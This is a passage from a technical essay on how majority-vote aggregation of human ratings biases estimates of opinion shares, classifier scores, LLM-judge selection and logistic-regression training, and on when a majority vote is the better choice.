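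A second simulation varied the size of the smaller group from 10% to 50% and the panel from 3 to 15 raters, with 10% spam and a fifth of the items divisive. Five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the group's opinions when it made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. The 5-rater and 15-rater panels in these two cases both have 1.5 members of the group on average, but 21% of the 15-rater panels have none. Deliberately recruiting from a small group is therefore much cheaper than enlarging every panel until it includes enough of the group's members.

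Ivey and colleagues score each method on whether it recovers each group's opinion, not on the population mean, but their set-up implies that the mean shifts too. If only the smaller group says yes to an item, the true share of yes answers is 0.20, while the expected majority label from five raters is 0.058.

Ivey and colleagues also tried the method on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the groups' answers better than models trained on majority labels or on individual ratings. Even models trained on majority labels often did better than those trained on individual ratings, presumably because voting removed some careless answers. For offensiveness, no two methods differed significantly. They take this to mean that disagreement about what is offensive didn't follow demographic lines in this dataset. It is one of the two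 datasets in which Maurer and colleagues found no overall demographic effects.

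## Effects on scoring and training classifiers

Developers test classifiers against majority-vote labels, and often train them on the same kind of label. Testing against these labels carries the aggregation bias directly into the classifier's score, and training on them makes its probabilities too extreme.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

When people disagree about toxicity, a developer has to decide what counts as a good answer before scoring a toxicity filter. Resnick and colleagues define a classifier's value as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater, and call this the subjective utility model. If the score is simple agreement and 60% of people consider a comment toxic (p = 0.6), labelling it "toxic" earns an expected 0.6 and labelling it "not toxic" earns 0.4.

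Under this definition, one rater per item is enough for an unbiased score. A random rater agrees with a yes with probability p and with a no with probability 1 − p, and these are the values the definition gives the two answers. The expected score on each item therefore equals the value of the classifier's answer, and the same holds for the average over items, however much p varies between them. This follows directly from the definition, so anyone who disputes the result has to dispute the definition. If there are several raters, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against each person's labels separately and then averaging the scores. The average is still unbiased and has a lower variance.

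Scoring against a majority vote replaces p with the expected majority label. In their counterexample, 60% of people would say yes to every item and the classifier always answers yes, so its true score is 0.60. Its expected score against voted labels depends on the size of the panel:

| Raters in the vote | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 |
| 9 | 0.733 |
| 25 | 0.846 |
| No limit | 1 |

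The score approaches 100% although four people in ten disagree with every answer.

The bias formula for three raters also applies to a classifier's score, with p replaced by the share of people who agree with the classifier. A three-person vote therefore raises the score on items where the classifier agrees with most of the population and lowers it on items where it doesn't. Any reasonably good classifier agrees with the majority on most items, so voted labels usually inflate its score.

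Here are the expected scores of two classifiers on the Beta(1,3) dataset from earlier, in which an average of 25% of people find a comment toxic:

| Classifier | Scored against one rater | Scored against three votes | Scored against everyone's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not toxic" | 75.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Always gives the population's majority answer | 78.1% | 84.4% | 100% |

No classifier can agree with a random person more than 78.1% of the time on this dataset, because people disagree too often. Resnick and colleagues open with the example of a company that measures 80% accuracy against a panel's majority vote and concludes that its model isn't ready. The company can't tell what that figure means without knowing how much the raters disagree. With three raters and comments like those in this dataset, 80% would be a poor result, since a program that never flags anything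 would match it, but 84% would be nearly perfect.

### Two classifiers in the wrong order

Biased scores do harm mainly because the bias differs between classifiers. Resnick and colleagues show this with the dataset described earlier, in which 35% of items have p = 0.9 and 65% have p = 0.3. They compare a classifier that always answers yes with one that always answers no.

| Labels | Always yes | Always no |
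|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Majority of three | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| Majority of five | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| Majority of everyone | 0.350 | 0.650 |

"Always yes" is the better classifier because a random person agrees with it slightly more often, thanks to the 35% of items on which nearly everyone says yes. Majority voting favors "always no" instead, because more items have a "no" majority and voting gives less weight to the size of each majority. A vote of the whole population gives the size no weight at all.

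This example depends on the true difference being very small, only two points. Two classifiers' scores can differ only because of items where they give different answers, and a three-person vote can shift the gap between them on those items by at most 19 percentage points. If they disagree about 10% of comments, three-person panels can therefore reverse their order only if their true scores are within about 1.9 points of each other. The top entries on a leaderboard are often that close, but a good filter and a bad one usually differ by more.

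Larger panels can reverse much wider gaps. Suppose two filters disagree about 100 comments. The first agrees with a 60% majority on 60 of them, and the second agrees with a 90% majority on the other 40. When scored against individual raters, the first filter matches 40 labels on average and the second matches 60. The result is about the same with three-person panels. With panels of 25, the first filter matches 50.8 labels on average and the second 49.2. If everyone votes, the first matches 60 and the second 40.

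### Comparing a classifier with people

Even the best possible classifier scores well below 100%, so Resnick and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers with panels of people. They define a classifier's *rater equivalence* as the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well. A value of 1.96 means that the classifier performs as well as a process that uses two raters on 96% of items and one rater on the rest.

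Classifiers and human raters must be scored against the same kind of label. In the Beta(1,3) dataset, two random people agree on about 70% of comments, while a filter that never flags anything matches 80% of three-vote majority labels. A developer who compared these two figures would conclude that the filter outperforms a person by ten points. Scored against a single rater, the filter matches 75% of labels, which cuts its apparent advantage to five points.

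Comparison with a human panel can make the 75% score of the filter that flags nothing look better than it should. If the panel also decides by majority vote, a panel of three agrees with a further rater 73.6% of the time and a panel of five 75% of the time, so the filter has a rater equivalence of five. Resnick and colleagues warn that a poor way of combining the panel's ratings inflates a classifier's rater equivalence, and this is an extreme case. Majority voting is a poor method here because it doesn't account for the fact that most comments in the dataset aren't toxic.

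Their own method, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, uses that information. It predicts the next rating from what followed the same pattern of ratings on other items. In this dataset, when one rater finds a comment toxic, the next rater does so only 40% of the time, so "not toxic" is still the better guess. That is also the best guess before anyone has rated a comment, and it already matches the filter's 75%, so the filter's rater equivalence falls from five to zero.

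### Choosing a language-model judge

Many developers now use a language model, known as a judge, to rate the output of other AI systems. They usually choose the judge by how often its ratings match the majority's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks where more than one answer can be reasonable. The standard approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the paper's alternative.

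The alternative is the *response-set* format, in which each rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, rather than picking one as in the usual *forced-choice* format. Suppose 30% of people accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If people who accept both always pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, 30% of the ratings will be "toxic". A judge that accepts the same answers in the same proportions, but picks "toxic" whenever both fit, will give "toxic" 70% of the time, so its majority label will be the opposite of the raters'.

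Keeping the shares instead of the majority labels reduces the apparent disagreement in this example to 40 points, but doesn't remove it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that one generally can't tell from forced choices which answers people would have accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake. The exception is a task with a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" for people who accept both yes and no.

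The earlier version compares several measures of agreement between a judge and people:

- **Hit rate** is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches the people's most common answer.
- **KL divergence** compares the shares of each forced-choice answer. It is 0 if they are identical, and its value depends on which set of shares is the reference.
- **Coverage** is the share of items on which the judge's answer is among those that enough people find reasonable.
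- **Mean squared error** compares how often people and the judge would accept each answer.

In a test on the Civil Comments data, Guerdan and colleagues used each measure to select one of five models as the judge. The ratings were forced choices, so they had to assume a probability that someone who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also find it a reasonable answer. The table shows the model selected at three values of this probability. The figure in brackets is the share of comments on which the judge and the human raters fell on the same side of a 50% threshold for toxicity.

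| Measure | Probability 0 | Probability 0.2 | Probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.42) |
| KL divergence of judge from people | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.42) |
| KL divergence of people from judge | Mistral Small (0.06) | Mistral Small (0.52) | Mistral Small (1.00) |
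| Coverage | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.96) |
| Mean squared error | Mistral Small (0.06) | Mistral Small (0.52) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.96) |
| Best judge available | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.61) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.68) | Mistral Small (1.00) |

The choice of measure matters, since even reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the selected judge. But keeping the shares doesn't always lead to a better choice in this table. Hit rate, which relies on majority labels, selects the best judge in the first two columns, where mean squared error selects one that is far worse. No measure selects the best judge in all three columns. The models are old, so the table is more useful as evidence about the measures than about the judges.

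The bracketed figures depend only on which side of the threshold each comment falls. So does what Guerdan and colleagues call prevalence, the share of items above the threshold. With forced choices and a 50% threshold, prevalence in the Beta(1,3) dataset is half the average share of people who find a comment toxic, so a judge could estimate prevalence perfectly and still give a very inaccurate picture of average opinion.

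In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. When the answer options covered every combination, a single rating per item worked as well as three ratings without those options. Careless raters did less damage than expected, because their mistakes lower every judge's measured agreement but often leave the ranking of the judges unchanged.

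### Judges that predict the share

Scoring against individual ratings removes the aggregation bias, but agreement scores still favour a judge that always gives the majority's answer. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, a judge that always picks that reply agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while one that picks it at random 60% of the time, matching the population, agrees only 52% of the time.

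A developer who wants the judge to report the share of positive ratings, p, can ask it for a probability and score the answer by its squared distance from one person's rating, coded as 0 or 1. The average squared distance is smallest when the answer equals the mean rating, which is p. The judge can therefore learn to estimate the share from many items with only one rating each.

Li and colleagues used this to train two language models as judges, comparing two ways of using about 50,000 votes. In the first, they trained the models on the average of ten votes for each of 5,000 pairs of replies. In the second, they used 50,000 pairs with one vote each and gave the models a reward based on the squared error for each pair. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each.

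| Method | Mean squared error of the predicted share | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, using the model's own probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| One vote on each of 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Single votes on many pairs also gave the better result for the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of examples. That is plausible, but the averaged votes were used with supervised learning and the single votes with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

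Temperature scaling is a much simpler repair that divides all of a model's log-odds by one number. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of yes and the probability of no. Dividing by a number above 1 pulls every probability towards one half. Temperature scaling alone achieved about four fifths of the best method's reduction in error for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen, so overconfidence caused much of the original error.

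The best judge was still not very accurate. Its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points. Sampling error in the ten votes used for testing accounts for at most 0.025 of the mean squared error, so without it the typical error would still be at least 23 points.

It is also unclear how well these judges would predict human opinion. The votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, and the answers of such personas are often far more concentrated than people's. Li and colleagues tested the judges on a dataset with three human experts per item, where the best-known version of their Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this only measures whether a judge picks the more popular reply, so a judge could score well while getting every reply's share of the vote wrong.

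### Training on majority labels

Training a classifier usually means adjusting it until its probabilities score well on a set of labels. If the labels are majority votes, the best-scoring probability for an item is the expected majority label instead of p.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022; updated October 2026) works out the consequences for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an item by a coefficient and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a yes. In the paper's basic model, every labeler answers yes with the probability that one true set of coefficients implies. The paper compares a regression trained on all the individual labels with one trained on a single majority vote per item.

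With enough items, both regressions estimate the right *direction*, meaning the sizes of the coefficients relative to one another. Majority voting preserves the direction because the expected label is above one half exactly when p is, so the two regressions have the same boundary between yes and no. The precise result requires some assumptions about the features, which hold if the features are independent and normally distributed.

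The regression trained on majority votes makes the coefficients too large overall, by a factor of roughly √k, where k is the number of labelers. The outcome of a vote is only in doubt when p is within about 1/√k of one half. The regression has to fit the switch from mostly "no" labels to mostly "yes" labels into this narrow band, so it needs coefficients about √k times as large to make its curve steep enough.

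For normally distributed features, the equations of Cheng and colleagues give a multiplier that approaches 0.91√k as k grows. This table shows roughly what the regression would predict for three items, if the true coefficients have a combined length of 1:

| Labelers per item | Coefficients multiplied by | True share 55% | True share 60% | True share 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 60% | 70% |
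| 3 | 1.54 | 58% | 65% | 79% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 63% | 75% | 91% |
| 25 | 4.5 | 71% | 86% | 98% |

A regression trained on all the individual labels would predict the true shares in every row. If a developer instead hires 25 people to rate each item and trains on the majority vote, the model treats a 70% opinion as nearly unanimous.

These errors don't necessarily cancel across a dataset either. On its training data, the average prediction of a logistic regression with an intercept (a constant added to the log-odds) always equals the share of yes labels, so the regression reproduces the labels' aggregation bias exactly. In the Beta(1,3) example, it would predict an average of 20% if trained on three-person votes and 25% if trained on all the ratings.

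The voted labels alone are also not enough to correct the distortion. A three-person vote on an item with p = 0.6 produces a yes with probability 0.648, and so does a single rater on an item with p = 0.648. Cheng and colleagues prove that no one can recover the size of the coefficients from majority votes without knowing the number of labelers and the shape of the curve. Even with that knowledge, recovery becomes harder as the number of labelers grows.

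In their basic model, the direction is already right, so dividing all the log-odds by the right number, as temperature scaling does, would correct the probabilities. To find that number, the developer would need to keep individual ratings for at least a small sample of items.

### How much accuracy the vote costs

Voting also affects how quickly the regression finds the right direction. For normally distributed features, the table gives Cheng and colleagues' rates, which describe what happens as the number of labelers per item, k, grows. The "curve" converts log-odds into probabilities, and it is wrong if labelers' answers don't follow the logistic shape that the regression assumes.

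| | Trained on all labels | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right curve: size of coefficients | Correct | Grows as √k |
| Right curve: variance of the direction | Falls as 1/k | Falls as 1/√k |
| Wrong curve: size of coefficients | Stays about the same | Grows as √k |
| Wrong curve: variance of the direction | Stops falling | Falls as 1/√k |

If the curve is right, going from one labeler per item to 100 cuts the variance of the direction by a factor of 100 when training uses all the labels. Training on majority votes cuts it only by a factor of about ten, roughly what ten labelers would achieve if all their labels were used. A majority label gives little information about the exact position of the boundary unless the vote could have gone either way, and with k labelers only about 1/√k of the items are that close.

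Majority votes are nearly as informative as the full set of labels when opinion is almost evenly split on most items, but they lose more information when most items are clear-cut. In the clear-cut case, extra labelers can also make the regression trained on votes less stable, because the votes become almost perfectly predictable from the features and the regression can keep improving its fit by making the coefficients larger. In some datasets, no best set of coefficients exists.

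Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on two real datasets and a larger, partly simulated one. Models trained on majority votes gave probabilities that matched the actual frequencies less well, and misclassified more examples, than models trained on all the labels. One of the real datasets, BlueBirds, has only 108 images but 39 labels for each. With that many labels, the theory for normally distributed features predicts that majority-vote training makes coefficients five to six times too large, enough to turn a 60% share into a prediction of about 90%.

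BlueBirds is a useful test of the mathematics, but its labelers were identifying a bird's species, not giving opinions. For subjective labels, the evidence in earlier sections is less clear. Muhumuza and colleagues found no significant benefit from soft labels, but they scored their model by how often it matched the majority label. That score doesn't measure the quality of the model's probabilities, where Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts the largest benefit. Resnick and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each rater's labels separately. It performed as well as or better than models trained on majority votes, and its uncertainty was related to how much the raters disagreed.

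### When the model's assumptions are wrong

Majority votes have an advantage over the full set of labels if the regression assumes the wrong curve. Training on all the labels then gives probabilities that are systematically too high for some items and too low for others, and the fitted direction depends on which of these items happen to be in the training data. Adding more items reduces this dependence, but asking more people about the same items doesn't.

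A regression trained on majority votes is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, because it depends mostly on where the curve crosses one half. The direction it estimates therefore keeps improving as labelers are added, at the same slow rate as before. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method that uses only majority votes can improve on this rate. They suggest that this robustness may justify cleaning labels by vote when modeling how people produced them is too difficult.

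This is a good argument for voting if the developer only needs to know which side of the boundary an item is on. Voting doesn't help estimate the population mean, because the coefficients still grow with √k and the probabilities become more extreme. Cheng and colleagues also describe how to avoid choosing between accuracy and robustness by first estimating the labelers' curves from the data and then training on all the labels. If the estimated curves are close enough to the real curves, the variance of the direction again falls as 1/k.

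All of these results assume that labelers lean the same way on each item, even if some are more reliable than others. That assumption fits people identifying a bird better than people with opposing views on what is offensive. In the simulation by Ivey and colleagues, two groups gave opposite answers to the divisive items, so no single boundary could describe both groups. A model trained on all their ratings could still learn the average share of yes answers, but it would need data on which group each rater belonged to in order to learn either group's views.

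## When a majority vote is the right choice

Suppose raters check whether a product photo shows a left shoe or a right one. Each photo has a correct answer, and a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time.

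If 70% of people find a comment toxic, the expected majority label from three votes is 8.4 percentage points too high, by the same binomial calculation. For the shoe, the same 8.4-point increase makes the label more accurate, because the target is 1 instead of 0.7.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
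| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 15.4% |

Grossi's second argument for the vote is that if the raters are independent, equally accurate, and better than chance, the majority's answer is the one that makes the observed votes most likely.

Even here, it pays to keep the vote counts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by d votes and each rater is right with probability a:

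1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)ᵈ)

If each rater is right 70% of the time, a unanimous panel of three is right 93% of the time, but a 2–1 majority is right only 70%, no better than a single rater. The average accuracy across all panels, 78.4%, doesn't show this difference, and neither does a dataset that stores only hard labels.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's 1785 theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both assumptions at once.

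The premises can conflict when items vary in difficulty. Suppose that raters vote independently on each item, and are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority of three is right 72% of the time, a majority of nine 69.9%, and a very large majority 66.7%. The raters are worse than chance on the misleading items. On an item picked at random they are better than chance, but their votes are no longer independent, because a misleading item makes every rater more likely to be wrong.

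Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared mistakes weaken a majority vote, using nine language models from seven model families. The models classified how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and the majority was right on 72.0% of pairs. Independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight improved accuracy by almost nothing. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of pairs.

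The "right" answer in this test was the majority vote of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Some of the models' errors are therefore just minority opinions. But voting also gave only a small gain in a test with clearer answers. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three models classified speakers in council meetings. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best of the three. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

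### When most raters are wrong

When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate, as the last row of the first table shows.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal in data from an earlier laboratory experiment. Students judged whether white blood cells in images were "blasts", which are cancerous cells. People tend to miss rare things, and when only 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Majority votes missed more, and the miss rate rose as the panels grew from one student to seven.

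The rise should be small if all the blasts are equally hard to recognise, since seven raters would increase 51.1% to only 52.4%. False alarms became rarer as the panels grew, and 90% of the cells were harmless, so overall accuracy may well have improved, though that would matter little for cancer screening.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment, in which 290 people competed for prizes on a medical labelling app. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images. When they also made up 20% of the images with feedback and people answered yes or no, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts, while nine-person majority votes missed fewer, about 28%. Showing more blasts in the feedback images reduced the misses further but caused more false alarms.

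Epping and colleagues asked other participants for probabilities instead of yes/no votes. They used images with known answers to correct first each person's probabilities and then the crowd's average. This cut the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, so most of the blasts that a yes/no vote missed could be detected from people's judgements.

### When one answer is rare

Rare answers cause trouble even if every rater is better than chance. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when no other rule can beat a majority vote at recovering true labels. Their main results assume yes/no items and independent, equally reliable raters who are right more often than not. If the raters also make mistakes equally often on both kinds of item, the vote is optimal exactly when

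error rate < share of items whose true answer is yes < 1 − error rate

When raters are wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote is the best guess for each item only if the true share of yeses is between 30% and 70%. If the share is only 20%, the odds that an item is a yes are 1 to 4 before anyone votes. A 2–1 vote for yes multiplies those odds by 7/3, giving 7 to 12, so "no" is still the better guess. The best rule for three raters is then to answer "yes" only if all three do.

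In a simulation with these numbers, the majority vote was right 78.6% of the time and the best rule 84.1%. Answering no to everything would be right 80% of the time and would require no raters.

However, neither rule labels the right share of items yes. The true share is 20%, but in expectation the majority vote labels 33% of the items yes and the best rule labels 9%. Choosing the most accurate label for each item can therefore give a wrong estimate of how common something is, even when every item has a correct answer.

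Purificato and colleagues also tested real datasets with known answers. In one with balanced classes and 20 raters per item, the majority vote and their best rule were both right 94.2% of the time. In another, 78.3% of the items had the same true answer, so always giving that answer would have beaten the majority vote, which was right 74.0% of the time.

On a third dataset, a method that estimates each rater's reliability scored 94.0%, compared with 90.5% for both the majority vote and the "best" rule. The method can outperform the "best" rule because that rule assumes all raters are equally reliable, which real raters aren't. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a simple majority is the wrong threshold when one answer is rarer than the raters' mistakes.

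### Hard labels for steps that are right or wrong

Soft labels can also be worse than hard labels for training when each item is either right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models to judge individual steps of mathematical solutions. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution from that point eight times. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the correct final answer. The hard label was "correct" if at least one completion did.

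With 3 million training samples, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 1.5 million samples on which a language model, checking each step, agreed with the original method about where the errors were. On the filtered data, models trained with hard labels did substantially better than those trained with soft labels at picking the best of eight solutions and at finding mistaken steps. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step only adds noise.

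This supports hard labels but not majority voting, because one success in eight completions was enough to label a step correct. Performance got worse as the threshold rose. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is hard and each completion succeeds only 30% of the time. At least one of eight completions will succeed 94% of the time, but a majority will succeed only 6% of the time. The failures are weak evidence about the step because most of them come from later mistakes. A comment that 30% of people find toxic is different, because the other 70% of ratings aren't mistakes.

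### Small panels and differences between groups

Voting can also treat groups of items differently. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap in the share of yes labels between two groups, such as comments that do and don't mention a minority. It proves that this gap approaches the gap in the true labels as panels grow, provided that enough of the raters are good. For small panels, it proves only an upper limit on the gap, which doesn't rule out that voting enlarges the raters' own bias.

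To illustrate both effects, suppose that half the comments in each group actually break the rules. Raters recognise 90% of these, but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless comments in one group and 40% in the other.

| Raters per comment | Flagged in the first group | Flagged in the second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 66.2% | 16.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 65.4% | 15.4 |
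| 9 | 50% | 63.3% | 13.3 |
| 25 | 50% | 57.7% | 7.7 |

The true gap is zero. Using three raters instead of one makes the bias slightly worse, and removing most of it takes large panels. If raters wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments in the second group, larger panels would never remove the bias.

Singer and colleagues report that voting amplified bias with fewer than 15 raters in their simulation, but I wouldn't treat 15 as a general threshold. In that simulation, half of each group's items were truly positive and, as far as the description shows, raters were equally likely to err in either direction. Any odd-sized panel should then label half of each group positive on average, however accurate its members are. The amplification may have come from chance or from the even-sized panels, where ties counted as yes. The mathematical results don't depend on the simulation, but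 how large a panel must be to be safe depends on how biased the raters are.

### Careless raters and dissenters

Some raters click at random. This is the best practical argument for voting on subjective labels, because the plain average is then biased too. If a share s of the ratings are coin tosses, the expected average is (1 − s)p + s/2, where p is now the share of attentive people who would say yes. Here are the expected results if 20% of ratings are coin tosses:

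| Share of attentive people who say yes | Plain average | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| 0.30 | 0.340 | 0.268 | 0.220 |

The three-person vote is closer to the truth than the average in every row. With this much carelessness, it is closer at every value of p except 0.5, where both are right, because the coin tosses pull the estimate towards one half and the vote pushes it away again.

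But the two errors are similar in size only by coincidence. With five raters, the vote overshoots and is further off than the average at p = 0.3. If 10% of ratings are careless instead of 20%, even the three-person vote is closer than the average only when p is below about 0.09 or above about 0.91. Relying on this cancellation requires knowing how many ratings are careless, and someone who knows that can correct the average directly.

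A majority vote also doesn't separate carelessness from dissent. Suppose that no attentive rater objects to one comment, but 20% of its ratings are coin tosses. Another comment has only attentive raters, and 10% of them object. Both comments get 10% yes ratings and have an expected three-vote label of 0.028. The vote removes most of the noise from the first comment, but also most of the real objections from the second.

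To tell careless raters from those who hold a minority view, a researcher needs to see how each rater answered many items. Checking how often a rater agrees with the majority isn't enough, because someone who is consistently in the minority will also look careless. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, reliability scores from an older method that assumes one right answer per item correlated at 0.58 with the raters' true reliability. Scores from their own method, which allows each group its own answer, correlated at 0.81. Their method still assumes that attentive members of a group all agree, so it treats a lone dissenter within a group as careless.

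### What the errors cost

Resnick and colleagues, writing about how to score a classifier, base the choice on whether each item has an objectively right answer and whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. They call the second property *equanimity*. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital may face a greater legal risk for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that 60% would have caught.

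| | All mistakes cost the same | Mistakes on obvious items cost more |
|---|---|---|
| No right answer | Score against individual raters | Score against individual raters |
| Right answer available | Score against the right answer | Score against individual raters |
| Right answer unavailable | No method has a general justification | Score against individual raters |

Majority voting isn't the recommended method in any cell. The case for it is strongest in the bottom-left cell, where it often helps a great deal. In one example, raters are right on 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones, and a classifier is right on 99% of both. The classifier appears to be right about 74% of the time when scored against single raters and 88% when scored against majority votes of five, which is much closer to the true 99%.

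Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel of a fixed size always gives a classifier the right score. A perfect classifier scores below 100% whenever the panel could be wrong. They also construct a case in which three-person votes rank two classifiers in the wrong order. The true scores are 74% and 64%. Single raters give 61.52% and 61.44%, which is the right order, but three-person votes give 63.14% and 63.31%.

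This example proves that a vote can do worse than a single rater, but it is a weak reason to prefer single raters. A test would need more than a million items to detect a difference of 0.08 points reliably, and in the same example, panels of seven or more restore the right order. Resnick and colleagues think the bottom-left case is uncommon in practice, because questions without a checkable answer are usually subjective and obvious mistakes usually do more harm.

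### Content policies

A written content policy can make it hard to tell which row of the table applies. As Resnick and colleagues note, many platforms treat their detailed rules as having one correct reading, so that a post either is "dehumanizing" or isn't. One can also read the policy as general guidance, which makes breaking it a matter of degree, as with the forum posts at the start. Majority voting makes sense if the rules have one correct reading, but it discards the quantity of interest if breaking them is a matter of degree.

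*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Clearer instructions can generally resolve the noise. A platform could therefore investigate which kind it has by clarifying a rule, having people rate the same posts again and seeing how much disagreement remains.

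One weakness of the test is that a rule can produce agreement by changing the question. If the platform redefines "dehumanizing" as containing one of 50 listed words, raters will agree almost perfectly, but their answers will no longer show which posts people find dehumanizing.

The platform has to keep or remove each post whichever reading it adopts, and there are good reasons to decide by majority vote even when there is no right answer. Grossi presents a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, which shows that when an odd number of voters choose between two options, majority rule is the only method that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. The majority's answer is also the one most likely to match a random person's, as the earlier comparison of losses showed.

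However, if leaving up a threat does more harm than deleting a joke, a platform can reasonably remove a post when only a third of the panel objects.

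## Estimating the population mean from all the ratings

A researcher can avoid aggregation bias by averaging all the ratings. If 12 of 40 randomly chosen people call a comment toxic, the estimate of p is 0.30. Its standard error is roughly √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), where p̂ is the share of yeses and k is the number of raters. Here that is about 7 percentage points. The formula fails for very small panels. If all three raters on a panel say no, it gives a standard error of zero, although a comment with p = 0.3 gets three noes 34% of the time.

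To estimate the mean for a whole dataset, the researcher averages each comment's ratings and then averages the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of the comments' averages divided by the square root of the number of comments. In the earlier Beta(1,3) example, 10,000 comments with three raters each had a mean of 25%. The comments' averages had a standard deviation of 0.296, so the standard error is 0.3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 24.4% to 25.6%. If a few people supply most of the ratings, this interval is too narrow, and the researcher should instead compute it by resampling raters as well as comments.

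Collecting extra ratings only for contested comments can bias the estimate. Suppose a researcher starts with three raters per comment and adds two more whenever the first three disagree. In the same dataset, averaging the comments' averages would then give 23.0%, because the extra ratings pull down averages that were too high by chance, while comments that got three noes by chance keep their zeros. Averaging all the ratings together would give 26.9%, because contested comments have more ratings and so count for more. Using only the first three ratings of each comment brings the expected estimate back to 25%.

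### Why hard labels can't be repaired

Many datasets contain only the majority-vote labels, which are compatible with very different true means. For example, if 12.5% of the labels in a very large dataset are "toxic", the true mean could be 12.5% or 25%. It is 12.5% if every comment strikes either everyone or nobody as toxic. It is 25% if the share of people who find each comment toxic follows a Beta(1,3) distribution and a very large panel rated each comment.

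Knowing the panel size narrows the range, but not by much:

| Raters per comment | Lowest possible true mean | Highest possible true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 32% |
| Everyone | 6% | 56% |

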